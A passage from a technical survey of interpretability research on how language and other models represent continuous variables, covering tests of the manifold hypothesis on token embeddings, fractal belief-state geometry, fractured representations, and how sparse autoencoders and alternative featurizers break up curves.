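| Model | Tokens | Rejections (p < 0.001) | Expected by chance | Rejections with p < 0.0001 | Expected by chance | Rises in slope |
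| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 50 | 11 | 5 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 32 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 50 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

The study says that its p-values account for multiple testing but doesn't describe the correction. If they are uncorrected, chance would produce most of the rejections. But 48 tokens across the four models have p-values below 0.0001, about three times as many as expected by chance. Seven tokens, with at least one in each model, remain significant even after a strict correction that limits the risk of any false rejection in a model to 5%.

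### How much a rejection shows

Although the test rejects only about 0.1% of tokens, one real exception is enough to refute the manifold hypothesis, because a manifold must look flat around every one of its points. The test also doesn't show that the other 99.9% of tokens have smooth surroundings, because it may have too few neighbours to detect a change of slope.

The better objections concern what counts as an exception. Of the 195 rejections, 172 involve only decreases in slope, which a smooth set with added noise would also produce. The other 23 depend on the assumed reach, because a ball larger than the reach can include a separate part of a smooth manifold. Robinson and colleagues set the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller, a sharply bending manifold could still fit the data.

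Uneven density can also change the slope. Suppose the tokens lie on a straight line but become exponentially denser in one direction. As a ball around any token grows, it includes more and more tokens on its denser side, so the slope rises from 1 to above 2 even though the line has no singularity. The rise would be gradual, but a test that fits a few straight segments to noisy counts might wrongly detect a corner.

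Some of the slopes are difficult to believe. For Llemma, the median slope is 4,096 at small radii, which is the full width of the model, and 11 at larger radii. With a slope of 4,096, increasing the radius by 0.25% would raise the number of tokens within it from one to the entire vocabulary. A slope this high mostly arises because a token's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it.

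Comparing groups of tokens gives better evidence that the dimension varies. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024) found a median dimension of about 16 for the 1,694 GPT-2 tokens that contain a digit and about 498 for the rest. The difference matters even if neither figure is accurate, because random error would not separate numbers from words. Robinson et al. concluded that the embeddings form a stratified space, with numbers on a stratum of much lower dimension.

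All of this concerns the input embeddings, not the hidden states in later layers. Each token has the same input embedding in every context, but later layers can combine it with information from other tokens, so a singularity at the input may not persist.

### Do singularities reach the output?

Robinson and colleagues proved that under some conditions it does. Suppose that all the token embeddings lie inside some smooth manifold of dimension d, without necessarily filling it. Let ℓ be the number of entries in each vector, w the number of tokens in the context window, and m the number of output tokens that a researcher collects. If

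2wd/ℓ < m ≤ w,

then for a generic transformer, meaning all but some exceptional ones, the map from prompts to outputs is an embedding. It sends different prompts to different outputs and preserves the topology of the space of prompts, including its singularities.

The inequality comes from counting dimensions. A prompt of w tokens has wd coordinates, and m output vectors have mℓ. A smooth map into a space with more than twice as many dimensions as its domain generically sends no two points to the same place. For example, a tangled loop of wire doesn't usually pass through itself in three dimensions, but its shadow on a wall usually crosses itself.

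With the median dimensions at small radii, Mistral meets the condition after 97 output tokens and Pythia after 217. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens, just more than its context window of 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193, twice its window. All four models meet the condition with the dimensions measured at larger radii, but using those dimensions is doubtful because the containing manifold must have at least as many dimensions as the highest-dimensional piece inside it. A median is too low as a bound for the same reason, although Mistral and Pythia would still meet the condition with their upper quartiles.

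A longer prompt doesn't remove the problem. Robinson and colleagues argue that if the space of single tokens has singularities, the space of token sequences can be a manifold for at most every other length. Their proof relies on a lemma that fails for some topological spaces (R. H. Bing found an exotic example in the 1950s) but holds for simple singularities such as crossings and changes of dimension.

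However, an embedding in this sense preserves only topology. It keeps a crossing or a change of dimension, but it may straighten out a cusp or a sharp bend. The neighbour counts can't distinguish these cases, so they can't show which of the rejected tokens would cause problems later. The researchers point to possible cusps in Mistral, at the tokens "ember" and "P", in a plot of three principal components. But projecting a smooth curve can create a cusp, as happens when (t, t², t³) is viewed along its first axis.

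Trained transformers may also be among the exceptions, because training doesn't choose weights at random. A singularity in the output space does not necessarily mean unstable behaviour. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to give more variable responses, but leave the experiment to future work. It would be fairly easy to run because they have published the list of tokens.

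### Words with two meanings

Polysemy, in which one word has several meanings, is one possible cause of singularities. If verbs form one surface and nouns another, a word that is both might lie where the surfaces cross. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier work that linked singularities in word embeddings to polysemy, and note that tokens such as "affect", "monitor", "wins" and "aunder" violate the fibre-bundle hypothesis. Adding an "l" to "aunder" makes "launder", which has different meanings for clothes and money.

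These examples are not very convincing without a comparison group. Many English words can be both nouns and verbs, and the same list includes "Malaysian", "Palestinian" and "Thankfully", none of which obviously has multiple meanings. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies, so if the ambiguity of words caused the irregularities, we would expect many of the same tokens to be irregular in both. Their two lists have no readable token in common. The researchers take this as a sign that training affects each model's embeddings differently, but chance would also produce lists with almost no overlap.

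### A game with changing numbers of objects

Curry, Lagasse and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game*, applied the same counting method to a network whose inputs are easier to interpret. They used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for a reward) to teach a small transformer-based agent to play a video game. The goal is to collect two coins in a dark room while avoiding moving spotlights. They recorded about 4,500 images from 250 games and estimated the dimension around each image's representation in the first transformer block.

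The estimates ranged from 6 to 21. Images with low estimates tended to come from the start of a game or contain few spotlights, while those with high estimates often contained many. We would expect this if the network tracks the objects on the screen, because each additional spotlight adds a position that can vary. In the two games that the researchers followed step by step, the estimate also rose around the time the agent collected a coin. The researchers suggest that the estimate rises when the agent has several options, such as fleeing a spotlight or heading for a coin, but two games are too few to establish this.

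The researchers measured each slope between a point's 50th and 90th neighbours. Sampling error alone would make such an estimate uncertain by roughly 15%. The difference between 6 and 21 is much too large to be noise, but the boundaries between the researchers' four clusters (6–8, 9–10, 11–13 and 14–21) are not reliable. The estimates also depend on the method, since using a fixed range of distances gave values of up to 45.

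Curry and colleagues also proved that for almost any sequence of whole-number slopes, one can construct a stratified space with a point whose neighbour counts follow that sequence. They present this as support for the method, but it makes the stratified hypothesis hard to refute. If rising, falling and constant slopes are all compatible with a stratified space, a plot of neighbour counts can be evidence against a manifold but only weak evidence for a stratified space. Confirming the stratified hypothesis would take something more specific, such as a prediction that the dimension rises by a fixed amount with each extra spotlight.

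Each stratum could still have a smooth parameterisation, but a researcher would have to know which one applies to a given activation.

### Beliefs that form a fractal

A set can also be non-smooth at every point. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted such a set from the theory of optimal prediction, then found it in a small transformer.

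They trained the transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between states that an observer can't see and emits a letter at each step. Their main example, Mess3, has three hidden states and three letters, A, B and C. The process might, for instance, stay in its current state with probability 0.7 and move to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It would then emit the letter matching the state it is now in with probability 0.8, and each of the other two letters with probability 0.1.

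To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs to keep track of how probable each hidden state is. These three probabilities form a belief state η. After letter x, the observer updates it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j and emitting x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

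An observer who knows nothing gives each of the three states a probability of 1/3. Seeing an A changes this belief to (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). A second A would then change it to (0.92, 0.04, 0.04), while a B would change it to (0.24, 0.67, 0.08). Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a flat triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

The beliefs don't fill this triangle. After an A, the probability of the first state is always at least 0.58. After a B or a C, it is never more than about 0.34, so no sequence of letters can lead to a probability of 0.45. The beliefs form three separate groups, one for each possible last letter. Each group splits into three smaller ones according to the second-to-last letter, and so on without end. With these probabilities, the result is a fractal dust, in which no piece looks like a line or a patch of a plane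 at any magnification.

A fractal's dimension doesn't have to be a whole number. If a pattern consists of three half-size copies of itself, the number of balls needed to cover it triples every time their radius halves, so its dimension is log 3/log 2, or about 1.58. The updates in Mess3 distort the pattern as well as shrinking it, so this formula doesn't apply exactly. A fractional estimate from a method such as TwoNN would not show that a representation is fractal, because TwoNN usually returns fractions for smooth manifolds too.

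### Finding the fractal in a transformer

The transformer was trained only on the letters, not the hidden states. Shai and colleagues recorded its 64-dimensional final residual stream and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state for each sequence. When they plotted the predictions, the result closely matched the theoretical fractal.

The controls matter because a regression fitted to targets that form a fractal could produce a fractal regardless of what the activations encode. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared for held-out sequences when the researchers fitted the regression to only 20% of the data. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. These results show that the belief can be read linearly from the activations. As with any linear probe, they don't show what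 the activations do in the other 62 dimensions.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. An observer working out where each group of three begins can be in 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The researchers could recover these states only from the activations of all the transformer's layers together. Distances between the recovered states matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The transformer therefore keeps information needed only for later predictions, and a description of one layer's activations would miss some of it.

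### How attention builds the pattern

The correct update processes the letters one at a time, but an attention head processes them all at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how small transformers, mostly with one layer, handle this difference.

The attention head uses just three directions, one for each letter, which point towards the corners of the triangle. It adds up the directions of all the letters so far, with weights that shrink with distance. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states, a letter n steps back has a weight roughly proportional to

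(1 − 3x)^n.

When x = 0.15, the weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, so a letter four steps back counts for about 9% as much as the current one. The latest letter determines the sum's rough position and each earlier letter adds a smaller adjustment, much like the digits of a number. The resulting fractal is not yet the right one.

Adding up independent adjustments can't be exactly correct, because in the example above a long enough run of As would push the probability of the first state above 1. The MLP then corrects the result by stretching some regions and compressing others. Piotrowski and colleagues found both fractals with principal component analysis. This method isn't given the beliefs, so it provides stronger evidence than the regression does that the fractal is a prominent part of the activations.

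The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is greater than 1/3. The process is then more likely to move to any given other state than to stay, and 1 − 3x is negative. A letter's influence should therefore change sign at every step, but attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head did learn an incomplete pattern and predicted less well. Transformers with two heads learned the full pattern because their heads used opposite directions and attended to alternate positions.

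### What the fractal does and doesn't rule out

The fractal shows that a set with few coordinates need not be a smooth curve or surface. But it lies in a flat triangle, and position in the triangle gives the belief exactly, so two smooth coordinates are enough to read a belief from an activation. The update rule is also smooth. The roughness comes only from applying it repeatedly to a sequence of separate letters.

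The gaps matter when a researcher steers the model or averages activations, because the midpoint of two activations can lie in a gap that no sequence reaches. That midpoint still represents a possible belief, and the later layers might process it as one, as with feature fields, but they never received such an input in training. Neither study tested this by changing the activations.

A real model can produce only part of the fractal. If it reads at most ten letters, there are 88,572 possible sequences, so at a fine enough scale its activations are separate points, like those for character counts. But longer sequences would reveal more gaps rather than fill in a curve.

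It is unclear whether language models contain anything similar. Shai and colleagues expect fractal-like structure in models of natural language, because such models must also update beliefs about hidden causes, but their experiments involved only three to five hidden states and two or three letters. They point out that natural language would require more belief coordinates than the residual stream has dimensions. A language model would therefore have to compress its beliefs, and nobody knows whether the fine structure would survive. They also haven't shown that linear readability is inevitable, and someone has hand-built a transformer that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

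### The same picture from two different networks

A representation can be smooth and low-dimensional but still badly organised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes one form of this, called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network handles one concept with several unconnected mechanisms, and entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. For example, a network's representation would be fractured if it counted apples and bricks in two separate ways, and entangled if the kind of object also interfered with the counting. Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that ordinary training by gradient descent tends to produce such representations.

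The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Since every neuron has a value at every pixel, researchers can display each neuron's values as a picture and see how the network builds its output.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Kumar and colleagues took an evolved network that draws a skull and rewrote it as a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to draw the same skull. The two networks' pictures look identical.

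The networks are very different inside. The evolved network is symmetrical from its early layers, because some neurons respond equally to a pixel and its mirror image, and later neurons build on them. Separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, some weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture. They found the same contrast between evolved and trained networks for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem. The disorder persisted when they used ReLU neurons throughout. It also persisted when they looked along principal components instead of individual neurons, so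 it is unlikely to come from using the wrong axes.

But smoothness doesn't distinguish the two networks. In both, the activations at any layer are a continuous function of the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, differentiable almost everywhere. A researcher could fit a two-dimensional surface to either set of activations without learning anything about the fracture. The evolved network differs because it represents the two halves of the picture as instances of one thing, so its surface nearly folds onto itself along the axis of symmetry. The sweeps changed the network's weights, so they show how easily it could become a different network rather than how its activations vary between inputs.

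### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues regard the picture networks as an analogy for large models, with each pixel as one prompt and the whole picture as everything the model knows. One weakness of the analogy is that a network that draws only one skull can do just as well by learning each half separately as by learning that skulls are symmetrical. A language model has to perform many related tasks with the same weights, so it benefits more from reusing one mechanism. Kumar and colleagues accept that training a network on many skulls might produce a unified representation, and they propose this experiment but have not run it.

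Gradient descent may not be the main cause either. Earlier work used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to evolve networks directly towards a target picture, without human choices along the way, and these networks were much more bloated than the originally bred ones. Kumar and colleagues think the route to the picture matters more. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared early, then a face, and only later a skull. Picbreeder's visitors may also have preferred symmetrical pictures and so supplied some of the organisation themselves.

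The evidence from large models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. It could also draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. These failures are compatible with fractured mechanisms, but they also have simpler explanations. For instance, replacing words is harder than replacing numbers because the result should remain grammatical.

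GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can answer every question correctly and still be fractured inside, as the trained skull shows. This is a fair point about the limits of behavioural tests, but it also means improved behaviour can't refute the hypothesis. Studies of mechanisms provide better evidence. One found that a network trained on the board game Othello used many narrow rules, some of which applied to a single position on the board.

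If a representation is fractured, a smooth curve fitted in one context may not apply in another. The evidence from language models is mixed. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses the same attention heads to count down in two different tasks, but Tiblias and colleagues found that the best-fitting shape for dates depends on the question. A more direct test would be to fit a curve to counts of one kind of object and then use it, without refitting, to change a model's answers about another kind.

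## What do sparse autoencoders do to a continuous variable?

Even when a network represents a variable on a smooth curve, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can break the curve into pieces, because its training does not require any single feature or fixed group of features to correspond to the whole curve. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways features can divide a curve between them: capture, shattering and dilution.

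### Three ways to cover a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with the angle θ as the variable.

In capture, a small fixed group of features accounts for every point. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough. If feature i points at the angle φᵢ and has the strength

zᵢ = ⅔(1 + cos(θ − φᵢ)),

the weighted sum of the three directions is exactly the point at θ. The strengths change smoothly all the way round, so together they act as coordinates for the whole circle.

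In shattering, the features split the circle into arcs that barely overlap. Suppose eight features are spaced 45 degrees apart and only the closest one is active. Each feature then covers a 45-degree arc, and the reconstruction leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. With 24 features, that falls to 0.6%.

In dilution, many features with overlapping ranges are active together. If 24 features are spaced 15 degrees apart around a circle and each is active within 45 degrees of its own direction, about six are active at any point. Moving 15 degrees switches one off and another on. Two directions can span the plane, so most of the six are redundant, but no small group covers the whole circle.

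All three arrangements can reconstruct the circle accurately, so a low reconstruction error isn't enough to tell which one an SAE has learned. Haiku has ten character-count features, and about two of them are active for most counts, which is closer to shattering than to dilution.

### When capture is guaranteed

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture follows from four conditions:

- The curve lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions.
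- Exactly k of the dictionary's directions span this subspace.
- The cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the curve with an error of at most λ.

The k features can then reconstruct the curve on their own, with an error at most proportional to λ.

For a circle, k is 2, so the similarity between any two directions in the dictionary must be below 1/3, which means they must be at least 71 degrees apart. For a curve in six dimensions, the minimum is about 85 degrees. Any tiling of a circle breaks this condition, because among any three directions in a plane, two have a similarity of at least 1/2. The theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that don't tile the curve, and it doesn't show whether training will produce such a dictionary.

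The proof also assumes that the code is computed by orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised method that repeatedly picks the direction that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and allows negative strengths. A trained SAE computes its code in a single pass, usually without negative strengths. Without them, it needs at least three directions to represent a circle centred on the origin, so it can't meet the conditions unless a bias term shifts the circle.

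### A test with known shapes

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each and placed all 48 at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of four points, each from a different shape. They then trained TopK SAEs, which keep only the k strongest features for each input, with 512 features and values of k from 3 to 25.

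Each shape was scored by how much of its true contribution remained after all features were deleted from the codes except the few whose decoder directions best explained it. The number of directions allowed was close to the shape's embedding dimension. The score was highest when about four features were active. With fewer active, the SAE shared features between unrelated shapes, and with more, it used many redundant features for each shape.

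The best score came with only four active features, which is surprisingly low. The shapes need an average of about 2.6 dimensions each, so four shapes need about ten coordinates, but four active features provide only one per shape. The score may have counted a shape as captured even when its features took turns being active, because it measures how many features the shape needs in total, not whether they are active together. Co-activation patterns were clearest with 8 to 16 active features, closer to the expected ten.

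The 48 shapes also need only about 126 dimensions in total, so many of the 512 features were available for tiling. Fewer might be available for a language model with many more concepts.

### Dilution in Llama

The same team then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 features, and the researchers analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. They tested the SAEs on nine concepts, including weekdays, years, temperatures, ages and colours.

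The SAEs did not capture the curves. As Bhalla and colleagues allowed more features, the reconstruction of each concept kept improving until the number of features was well above the concept's embedding dimension. Individual features responded to limited, overlapping ranges of values, and they conclude that the SAEs had diluted the curves.

Some of the extra features may have represented other differences between the prompts. The prompts for sentence length, for instance, were 5,000 Wikipedia passages, which differ in much more than length. When the variable was the year, most SAEs learned some features for the decade and others for the last digit. Llama's tokeniser splits a year such as 1995 into "199" and "5", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, so the features for the last digit may simply detect that token.

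### Why would an SAE tile a curve?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as a problem of dividing a limited number of features between concepts. If concept i occurs in a share pᵢ of inputs and the SAE gives it nᵢ features, the expected loss is

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …,

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on concept i when it is present. This formula assumes that each feature serves only one concept and that different concepts occupy perpendicular subspaces.

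If every concept is a single direction, each needs only one feature, and a larger SAE learns rarer concepts. A curved concept can keep absorbing features because each additional one reduces the error a little. In the shattered circle, going from 24 features to 25 reduces the error by about 0.00045. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, if the circle occurs in 1% of tokens, the 25th feature reduces the expected loss about as much as learning a new concept that occurs once in 225,000 tokens. Learning a rarer concept would reduce the loss less.

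How serious this becomes depends on how quickly concept frequency and loss fall. Michaud and colleagues assume that the ith most common concept has frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α) and that the loss on a concept represented by n features falls as n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of concepts the SAE learns grows in proportion to its size. If β is less than α, most of the new features go to common concepts. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times as large would learn only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation with a single curved concept, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts.

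A one-dimensional curve alone is unlikely to cause this. The shattered circle's error falls roughly as 1/n², so β is about 2 until the sparsity penalty dominates. The researchers measured a β of only about 0.05 for spheres in six to eight dimensions, which can absorb at least 10,000 features. They are unsure about curves that ripple through many dimensions.

They also leave open whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because neither rate is known. They suggest an α of 0.5–0.7, based on how often the features of two public SAEs are active. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1 + α) in their formula, which would make α negative. Another estimate, 0.07–0.34, comes from the scaling laws of language models, and they call it highly speculative.

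Their strongest argument against the harmful regime is that tiling stopped early when a concept's intensity varied. When intensity, measured as distance from the origin, ranged from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs gained little from having more than about two features per dimension, one for each side of each axis. This is probably because the range of angles over which a feature is active then depends on the radius. A feature with a threshold of 0.9 is active within 26 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1, within 63 degrees on a circle of radius 2, and never on a circle of radius 0.5. If intensity varies in Llama too, the dilution there needs another explanation, such as interference between concepts, which this model leaves out.

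### Jumps in the code

Some SAEs also produce discontinuous codes. In a TopK SAE, a feature switches off when another overtakes it and takes its place among the k strongest. At that moment both have the same strength s, so one entry of the code drops from s to 0 while another jumps from 0 to s. The code moves a distance of √2 · s, however little the input has moved. If the two features' directions have a cosine similarity of c, the reconstruction moves by

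s√(2 − 2c),

which is small if the directions are nearly parallel.

On the shattered circle, this happens at every boundary between two features. The table gives the jumps for the case where only one feature is active at a time.

| Features on the circle | Jump in the code | Jump in the reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 1.31 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 1.40 | 0.26 |
| 360 | 1.41 | 0.02 |

Finer tiling makes the reconstruction almost continuous but doesn't reduce the jumps in the code. These jumps would also occur on an open curve, so they don't come from the circle's topology, unlike the jump from the last number back to the first when the weekdays are numbered.

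In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature stays at zero until its input reaches a threshold and then starts at that threshold value, so the code jumps there too. A sparse code can also be continuous. With the ordinary ReLU function, feature strengths grow from zero, so the code has kinks but doesn't jump.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with all of these rules but didn't measure how often or how far their codes jump. The size of a TopK jump depends on the weakest active feature, so it may be small when dozens of features are active. Still, two nearly identical activations can have different lists of active features, and a researcher who compares only the lists may wrongly conclude that the concept has changed.

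### Labels, repeated runs and steering

Bhalla and colleagues attribute three problems to tiling: misleading labels, features that differ between training runs, and unreliable steering. They present evidence about the first two but not about steering, and they didn't test whether tiling causes any of the three.

A feature's label can be accurate but incomplete. Goodfire gives the example of two features at opposite ends of the temperature curve, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Neither label shows that both features belong to one scale. Goodfire observed that features cover limited ranges but didn't measure how often this misleads people or automated labelling systems.

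To test reproducibility, they compared features from different SAEs. The decoder directions and the codes for random text matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given curve matched well, which suggests that the SAEs had divided the same curve in different ways. Some agreement was inevitable, though, because SAEs that reconstruct a curve accurately must all preserve the positions of points on it. The comparison also covered different types of SAE, so it doesn't show how much of the variation between repeated runs of one type comes from tiling.

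The explanation for poor steering is an inference from geometry. To move along a tiled curve, one feature must weaken as the next gets stronger. On the unit weekday circle, adding the full Thursday direction to a Monday activation without removing Monday's gives a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, only 0.45 from the centre. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama smoothly between average activations for neighbouring values, but they didn't compare this with steering by single features.

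### Putting the pieces back together

If the features for one curve are scattered through the dictionary, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Grouping features with similar directions is unreliable, because features on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and features that capture the same curve may be perpendicular to each other. Engels and colleagues nevertheless found the weekday and month circles this way.

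Bhalla and colleagues group features by when they are active. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, then fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. It gives each pattern of active features a probability proportional to

exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j are active together more often than the rest of the pattern would predict, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

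Either a positive or a negative coupling between features can indicate that they share a curve. In capture, a small group has mostly positive couplings because its features are active together, whereas in shattering, a large group has mostly negative couplings because its features are rarely active together. Dilution mixes the two patterns, which makes the groups harder to find. The method therefore clusters features by the size of their couplings, ignoring the sign, and checks whether each group's codes occupy only a few dimensions.

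In Llama, this method recovered the features for temperature, colour and political bias without labels. It also found a group of features for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which the researchers hadn't been looking for. Of the five similarity measures they compared, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of co-activation separated known concepts best, but the comparison used only three features from each of three concepts.

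Mutual exclusion is also weak evidence of a continuous variable. Features for seven unrelated categories would exclude one another just as features for seven stretches of a circle do, and checking the number of dimensions doesn't test what lies between the features. The researchers regard regrouping as a workaround until someone develops a better kind of dictionary.

### Block-sparse featurizers

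Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, propose a dictionary of small subspaces. A block-sparse featurizer groups its directions into blocks of b and reconstructs an activation as

x̂ = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …,

where each Dᵢ contains b directions and each zᵢ is a list of b numbers, which may be negative. Only a few blocks are active at once, but all the numbers in an active block can vary freely. One block of two perpendicular directions can therefore represent a whole circle, with the strengths cos θ and sin θ. An SAE is roughly the case b = 1, except that its strengths usually can't be negative.

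Two of the three versions keep the k blocks whose lists zᵢ have the largest norms, so their codes can still jump when one block replaces another, but not as a point moves within a block. The third reduces every list's norm by a fixed amount and removes the lists that reach zero, which makes its code continuous.

On artificial sums of shapes, single blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each shape's contribution, while single SAE features recovered about 53%. This comparison favours blocks because a single direction can account for at most half of a circle's variance, or a quarter if its strength can't be negative. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made the comparison fairer by regrouping the SAE's features after training. It used 64 straight and 64 curved concepts, four at a time, and measured the average R² for each concept's contribution.

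| Method | Concepts occur independently | Some concepts tend to occur together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single SAE features | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE features regrouped by two methods | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Regrouping removed most of the difference when concepts occurred independently. It was less accurate when they occurred together, because features for different concepts were active at the same time.

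Fel and colleagues measured how many bits they needed to describe an activation in the image model DINOv3 to a given accuracy. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. Much of the saving comes from having fewer items to list. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits, while specifying which 64 of 32,768 features are active takes about 664. Even when they allowed 16 directions per block, the blocks used only about three on average.

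They also returned to the image model InceptionV1, which has well-known neurons for curved lines at different orientations. It takes several neurons or SAE features to cover the range of orientations, but a single block covered all of it. Three waves, repeating once, twice and three times per full turn, accounted for 89% of the block's variance. In the image generator SDXL, moving within a block changed details of objects such as pretzels and hats. The researchers show example images but don't measure whether this works better than steering with SAE features.

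Blocks don't completely prevent curves from breaking up. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting points. Line segments, helices and tori each nearly always ended up in a single block, but other shapes sometimes split across two. Changing the number of blocks didn't help. A new selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered concepts from 77% to 90%. In real image models, most of the concepts they examined were still split across several blocks.

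Fel and colleagues tested blocks only on image models, and they suspect that blocks would not suit language models if applied directly. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) applies the method to models that control robots. No one has yet shown that blocks recover weekdays or character counts better than SAEs do.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

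Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did test an alternative on language models. A mixture of factor analysers divides activation space into overlapping regions. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a flat subspace of local directions Wₖ, so an activation in that region is approximately

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where z gives its position relative to the centre. This resembles the way mathematicians cover a manifold with overlapping patches. Eight straight pieces can stay within 0.04 of a unit circle, whereas eight SAE directions miss it by up to 0.38 if only one is active at a time.

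The model gives each region a weight equal to the probability that the activation came from it. These weights vary smoothly, so they avoid the jumps of a TopK code, but they can still change very quickly. If two equally common, round regions have centres ten standard deviations apart, the weight on one region rises from 1% to 99% over less than a tenth of the distance between the centres.

The researchers trained mixtures with up to 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered one word in different contexts, while others covered broad topics such as film genres. Larger concepts still spread over several regions. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. The method therefore divides large concepts into pieces, as sparse autoencoders do, but each region has its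 own coordinates.

By one measure, 96% of a typical mixture decomposition was interpretable, compared with 29% for SAEs, but the two were judged by different standards. A language model judged whether each SAE feature's existing description fitted the text, while graduate students judged whether nearby activations in the mixture's local coordinates had something in common that distant ones lacked.

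The causal tests are more comparable. One measured whether a method could find and change the part of an activation that represents a fact, such as the continent a city is in. In Llama, the mixture scored 81.6 for continents, an SAE scored 70.6, and distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples, scored 81.1. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixture scored 70.5, the SAE 65.6 and distributed alignment search 91.7.

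Shafran and colleagues also steered the models by moving activations towards a region's centre. A language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the intended concept. In Gemma, the median score was about twice the median for steering with SAE features. In Llama, it was about a third higher overall, though the advantage didn't hold at one of the two layers. Describing the concept in the prompt worked better than either method. These results are consistent with positions steering better than single directions, but the researchers didn't test movement along a continuous variable.

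The main objection to these mixtures is that they assign an activation to a region instead of separating the concepts that add up to it. If a text can mention any of seven weekdays and any of 100 cities, a method based on sums needs terms for 107 items, but a mixture may need 700 regions, one for each combination. On the artificial sums of shapes that Fel and colleagues used, a mixture recovered only 38% of each shape's variance. Adding the regions' subspaces together instead of averaging over them raised this to 88%, but the researchers call this a heuristic because the result no longer corresponds to a coherent statistical model.

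## Does a network respond smoothly to small changes in its activations?

Even when activations lie on a smooth curve, later layers may respond abruptly to small changes along it. Such abruptness is a property of the network, unlike the jumps in a sparse autoencoder's code, which come from the autoencoder.

### What the architecture guarantees

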